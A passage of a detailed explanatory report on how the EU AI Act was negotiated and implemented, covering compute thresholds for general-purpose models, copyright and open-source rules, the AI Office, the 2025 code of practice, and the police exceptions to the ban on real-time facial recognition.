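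According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. Researchers had suggested 10^26 as an example in a July 2023 paper on regulating advanced AI, and the United States had used it in an executive order that October. That threshold would probably have covered no model on sale in 2023, which fit Spain's October plan to regulate the next generation. A threshold of 10^25 would cover some existing models. Hacker named GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others, but still thought the threshold was too high.

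Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU would soon have to regulate far more companies than it had expected. He noted that many companies, probably including Mistral, had already spent more than $10 million on a training run.

Any fixed threshold will also become less accurate over time, because developers can make smaller models more capable with better data. A dangerous model may then fall below the threshold while a harmless one exceeds it. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold and designate models individually, which is reasonable but depends on the Commission noticing the problem in time. Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's original proposal, later complained that solid laws do not come from "alarmism and time pressure" (Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*).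 The threshold fits his complaint, since negotiators changed it tenfold within eight days without a public explanation.

### Copyright and open-source models

EU law has allowed companies to copy protected works for text and data mining since 2019, unless the rightholder has opted out. The Act requires every GPAI provider to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. Under the recitals, the duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage by training under weaker copyright rules abroad.

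Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. Parliament had originally asked for a summary of copyrighted material only, which would have required developers to work out the legal status of billions of documents. The new summary covers all content but in less depth. Under a recital that Parliament proposed, a provider can list its main datasets and describe the other sources. Six technology and industry associations objected in late November that copyright law was already comprehensive.

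Late in the negotiations, on 28 November, Spain asked the ambassadors whether they could exempt open-source models that posed no systemic risk. Under the final Act, a developer does not have to supply technical documentation to authorities or to companies building on its model if it releases the model under a free licence and publishes the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), architecture and information on use. Much of the information in that documentation is already public. The developer must still meet the copyright duties, because publishing the weights does not reveal what data it used. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose open release is both more useful and more dangerous because it lets anyone study the model or remove its safeguards.

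### The AI Office

Tudorache argued that national enforcement alone could not control large providers, and Spain agreed that expertise on these models was too scarce to spread over 27 countries. Spain proposed an AI Office that would look like an independent organisation but sit inside the Commission. Its late November draft still had "[Commission/AI Office]" in many places. The Act gives the legal powers to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the Office.

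The Office can demand documents, test a model through remote access, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to dangerous models, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. National authorities kept most of the supervision of AI systems, which made the Office easier for governments to accept.

### How the rules have worked since

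Thirteen independent experts drafted the code of practice, with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. The dispute over how much to leave to developers soon resumed. In March 2025 Benifei and other current and former lawmakers protested that the latest draft made it voluntary to test for some risks, including discrimination and disinformation (Fortune (2025)). The final code, published on 10 July 2025, requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to analyse four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but signatories must also look for other risks to fundamental rights.

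Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

On 18 July 2025 the Commission also published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. Its working paper had suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOPs (Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025)), and the guidelines raised it to 10^23. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. This one-year gap resembled the observation period that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, except that the power to impose penalties took effect automatically at the end.

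Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office will also supervise AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model (IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*). National authorities will still supervise such systems in law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

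## How were police use of AI and the final deal settled?

Parliament and the Council agreed on police use of AI late on 8 December 2023, at the end of the last trilogue. The Act bans police from using faces or other biometric data to identify people in public places in real time. But each member state may allow it for three purposes: to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent attacks, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of crime. Police may still use most of the other tools that Parliament wanted to ban, usually under the rules for high-risk systems.

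### The gap and Spain's package

Real-time remote biometric identification can be used, for example, to compare every face passing the cameras at a station entrance with a watch list. The Commission proposed to ban police from doing this, with three exceptions. Police could still use the technology to search for victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in any of the 32 offences on the European Arrest Warrant list, provided the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

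Parliament deleted all three exceptions, while the Council widened them. Under the Council's text, a threat no longer had to be imminent, and police could also act to protect health and critical infrastructure. They could look for suspects in other offences too, if those offences carried a maximum sentence of at least five years.

The Council of the EU note of 17 October outlined Spain's package for closing this gap. Governments would accept a few of Parliament's additional bans, and the Act would classify the other uses Parliament wanted to ban as high-risk. The EU would monitor how police used the exceptions, and nearly all the police exemptions that the Council had written into other parts of the Act would stay. The package favoured the Council, because police can lawfully use high-risk systems. Spain told the ambassadors in November that it knew of their "very limited flexibilities" on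 bans.

### Real-time identification

In October Spain proposed to narrow each exception. Police could search only for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, and the list of offences would shrink from 32 to 16. Spain also restored most of the Commission's wording on threats. It suggested possible safeguards, including a judge's decision for each use and reports to an EU body, perhaps twice a year, giving the number of people on the watch list and the system's error rate.

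The table shows how the main conditions changed. The Council presented the December text during the last trilogue, and Henning published it in full in *The Member States' Wish List*.

| Condition | 17 October | 24 November | Council text, December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences on the list | 16 | 13 | 19 | 16 |
| Who authorises each use | A judge, as one option | A judicial or independent administrative authority | A judicial authority | A judicial authority, or an independent administrative one whose decision is binding |
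| Deadline for requesting approval in urgent cases | Not given | 48 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Who learns of each use | The market surveillance authority, as one option | A national reporting system | The market surveillance authority | The market surveillance and data protection authorities |

Spain's Council of the EU note of 24 November had the shortest list of offences. It also required each offence to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, and this requirement remained in the Act. When the ambassadors discussed the note on 29 November, several wanted fewer limits on police. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained the minutes for Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, and reported on them in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. The minutes show that Greece wanted any ban to explicitly exclude prisons and border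 zones, while France, Italy, Hungary, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia asked for a longer list of offences. These seven countries represented about a third of the EU's population, nearly enough to block a law, and the Council's next text had six more offences.

The October list of crimes and the final list, in the European Commission's *Annex II*, each have 16 entries, 14 of them largely the same. Negotiators dropped the entries for arson and for racism and xenophobia, and added environmental crime and the unlawful seizure of aircraft or ships. Armed robbery and sabotage were left out in November and restored in December. Computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods appeared only in the Council's December text.

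Article 5 of the final Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds the search for missing persons to the first exception and omits critical infrastructure from the second. Police may use a system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and only for the time and area strictly necessary. They must first assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it, although registration can wait in an emergency. If the authority refuses approval, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. A match alone cannot justify a decision that harms a person's legal position.

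The three exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them, and those states can choose stricter rules. Each year authorities must report the number of requests and their results to the Commission. The October plan to report watch lists and error rates was dropped, which will make it harder to judge how often the cameras misidentify people.

### The other bans and exceptions

The next table covers the rest of the package. In it, "post" identification means searching recordings, and the large EU databases are the shared systems for borders, visas, asylum and police cooperation.

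| Subject | Parliament | Council | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Post" identification | Ban, unless a judge approves a search linked to a serious crime | High-risk | High-risk; police need approval for targeted searches, with an exception for first identifying a suspect |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | No ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
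| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting people by sensitive or protected traits | No ban | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for police |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban | No ban at first, but open to one | Ban |
| Predictive policing | Ban on predicting offences from profiles, traits or past behaviour | High-risk | Ban only on predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits |
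| Registration of police systems | No exemption | Exempt | Registration in a non-public part of the database, with less information |
| AI in large EU databases | Compliance within four years of the Act's entry into force | Older systems exempt unless they change significantly | Compliance by the end of 2030 for older systems |
| Urgent use before a conformity check | A judge must approve exceptions for public security | No judge; police may start before asking the authority | The Council's rule, with supervision by the Commission |
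| National security | Only exclusively military systems excluded | Excluded | Systems used exclusively for national security excluded |

Scraping was the easiest item to settle, because delegations had already told Spain that they could accept a ban on building facial recognition databases from pictures collected indiscriminately online or from CCTV.

At an October meeting, Spain's ambassador called predictive policing an important tool, according to Maggiore and colleagues. Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries that admitted using it. A month later, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban. Under the final text, police may not rate a man as a likely burglar based only on his age, neighbourhood and personality, but they may use software to help assess whether he took part in a burglary if they already have verifiable facts linking him to it. Parliament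 had also wanted to ban predictions about groups. Fair Trials, the campaign group that published *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act*, had sought a full ban since 2021.

France pressed hard to keep some biometric categorisation. On 24 November it told the Council that police should be able to search for people expressing a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The Council's December text would have allowed categorisation by race, religion or politics when the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. The final Act omits that condition but exempts the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues read this as leaving police free to use such systems. The exemption could also be read more narrowly, because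 the same sentence is about labelling and filtering lawfully acquired datasets.

The Council also secured smaller concessions. Normally two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but national or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Negotiators removed crime analytics, in which software searches large datasets for hidden links between people, from the high-risk list, along with checks on whether travel documents are genuine. Parliament gained a new high-risk category for systems that identify people in border management, but its proposal to add forecasts of migration trends failed.

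### National security

France had insisted since November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act be "maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported it at a later meeting. A year later, Spain told the ambassadors that Parliament seemed to have no flexibility to accept the Council's wording. Spain suggested one sentence preserving governments' powers over national security and another excluding military and defence systems.

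The final Act has both sentences but adds national security to the second, so the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whoever carries out the work, including external contractors, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* pointed out. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues.

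The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for national security, so ordinary policing of a demonstration remains under the Act. Their conclusion that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI to watch climate protests therefore goes too far. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also told them that EU judges interpret national security narrowly and require governments to justify relying on it. The danger is that a government makes the first decision itself, often in secret, and a court may review it only years later.

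### The case against the exceptions, and the replies

Campaigners argue that limits on whom police may look for do little to protect everyone else, because live facial recognition has to scan every face to find one person. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, warned in 2020 that biometric surveillance would end anonymity in public places. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually begins after a violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain or do not trust the authorities to listen. The civil liberties group Statewatch warned in *Cop out* that authorities might use AI to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, although it knew of none doing so.

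Tudorache defended the deal, saying that the Act protected citizens against abuses of technology by public authorities. Just before the last trilogue, Benifei had said that Parliament could accept some exceptions if supervision was independent, so that the state did not check itself (Baccini (2023), in *22 hours not enough*). The French, Greek, Italian and Portuguese governments did not answer Investigate Europe's questions. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer who criticises governments' use of algorithms, told the journalists that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

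Ekker is right about the law, but it offers less protection in countries where courts are slow or governments ignore them. An EU-wide ban would have mattered most in those countries.

### Three days in December

The last trilogue began at about 15:30 on Wednesday 6 December. At one point the Council mistakenly announced an agreement on its website and quickly removed the entry. The negotiators spent the first night mainly on other subjects, including foundation models. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators turned to the bans only at 6 a.m., when everyone was exhausted.

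The Council's text on bans and police exceptions, headed "final deal", divided Parliament's team. Henning, citing Euractiv, reports that Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of Parliament's social democrats, whose party governed Spain and wanted a successful Presidency. Benifei opposed them. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans.

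Breton suspended the talks early on Thursday afternoon, after 22 hours, until nine the next morning. "We need to sleep so we can reassess the texts," one participant told Reuters, as quoted in IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. On Friday the two sides examined proposals in separate rooms, with staff meetings in between, and tried to agree on safeguards for biometric identification. They reached a deal shortly before midnight.

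Published totals for the negotiations range from 36 to 38 hours. Breton (2023) gave 37 in *The European AI Act is here!*, which matches the 22-hour first session plus about 15 hours on Friday. Manila Bulletin's *EU strikes deal on landmark AI law* (2023) gave 36, also excluding the break between sessions. The one-hour differences probably depend on when people stopped counting. Agence Europe reported 32 hours while the second session was still under way. Including the break of more than 19 hours, the trilogue lasted about 56 hours.

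Breton said afterwards that nobody wanted mass surveillance in Europe and that the ban on live facial recognition had only "a small number of well-defined exemptions".

### From the deal to the law

The politicians had agreed on principles, but staff still had to write much of the text. SHARE Foundation's *EU proposal of the AI regulation adopted* predicted a dozen technical meetings, starting the following week.

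The limit on "post" identification became weaker in one respect between the announcement and the final law. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, said police could use the technology only to search for someone convicted or suspected of a "serious crime". The final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, refers to any "criminal offence". Police must request approval from a judicial or administrative authority no later than 48 hours after starting, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence.

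If a shop's camera records a thief, police can compare the image with a database without approval. Once they have a name, they need approval to look for that person in recordings from around the city. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a missing person.

The missing word does not prove that staff departed from the deal, because a press release is not a legal text. Staff did not invent the other concessions either, since Spain had suggested in October both the exemption for first identification and approval by an administrative authority. But Parliament had told the public that the limit was stricter than it turned out to be. The press release and the Council's December text also mentioned only judicial authorisation for live identification, while the Act also accepts authorisation by an independent administrative authority.

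Belgium, which now held the Presidency, presented the final text on 24 January and refused to reopen it. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that France, still unhappy about the rules for AI models, tried to delay the vote and find allies against the deal. Germany decided that week to support the text, and Italy chose not to oppose it. The French government was divided. Its interior ministry was satisfied with the police exceptions, while its culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders. The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Austria added a statement of concern about data protection and the law enforcement exceptions.

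Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. They signed it on 13 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

### National use since February 2025

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on them, which are not binding (Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*).

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride. Attending a banned march is not among the 16 offences in Annex II, so using live facial recognition to find participants would breach Article 5.

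The French case that Maggiore and colleagues cite falls outside the ban on biometric identification. In May 2023 France's constitutional court approved AI video surveillance for the Paris Olympics under a law that did not allow facial recognition. The software looked for events such as crowd surges or abandoned bags.

For now, police have more freedom to search recordings than to scan people live. After the 2026 amendment, the duty to seek approval for searching recordings applies only from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Until then, the main limits are data protection law and national rules.
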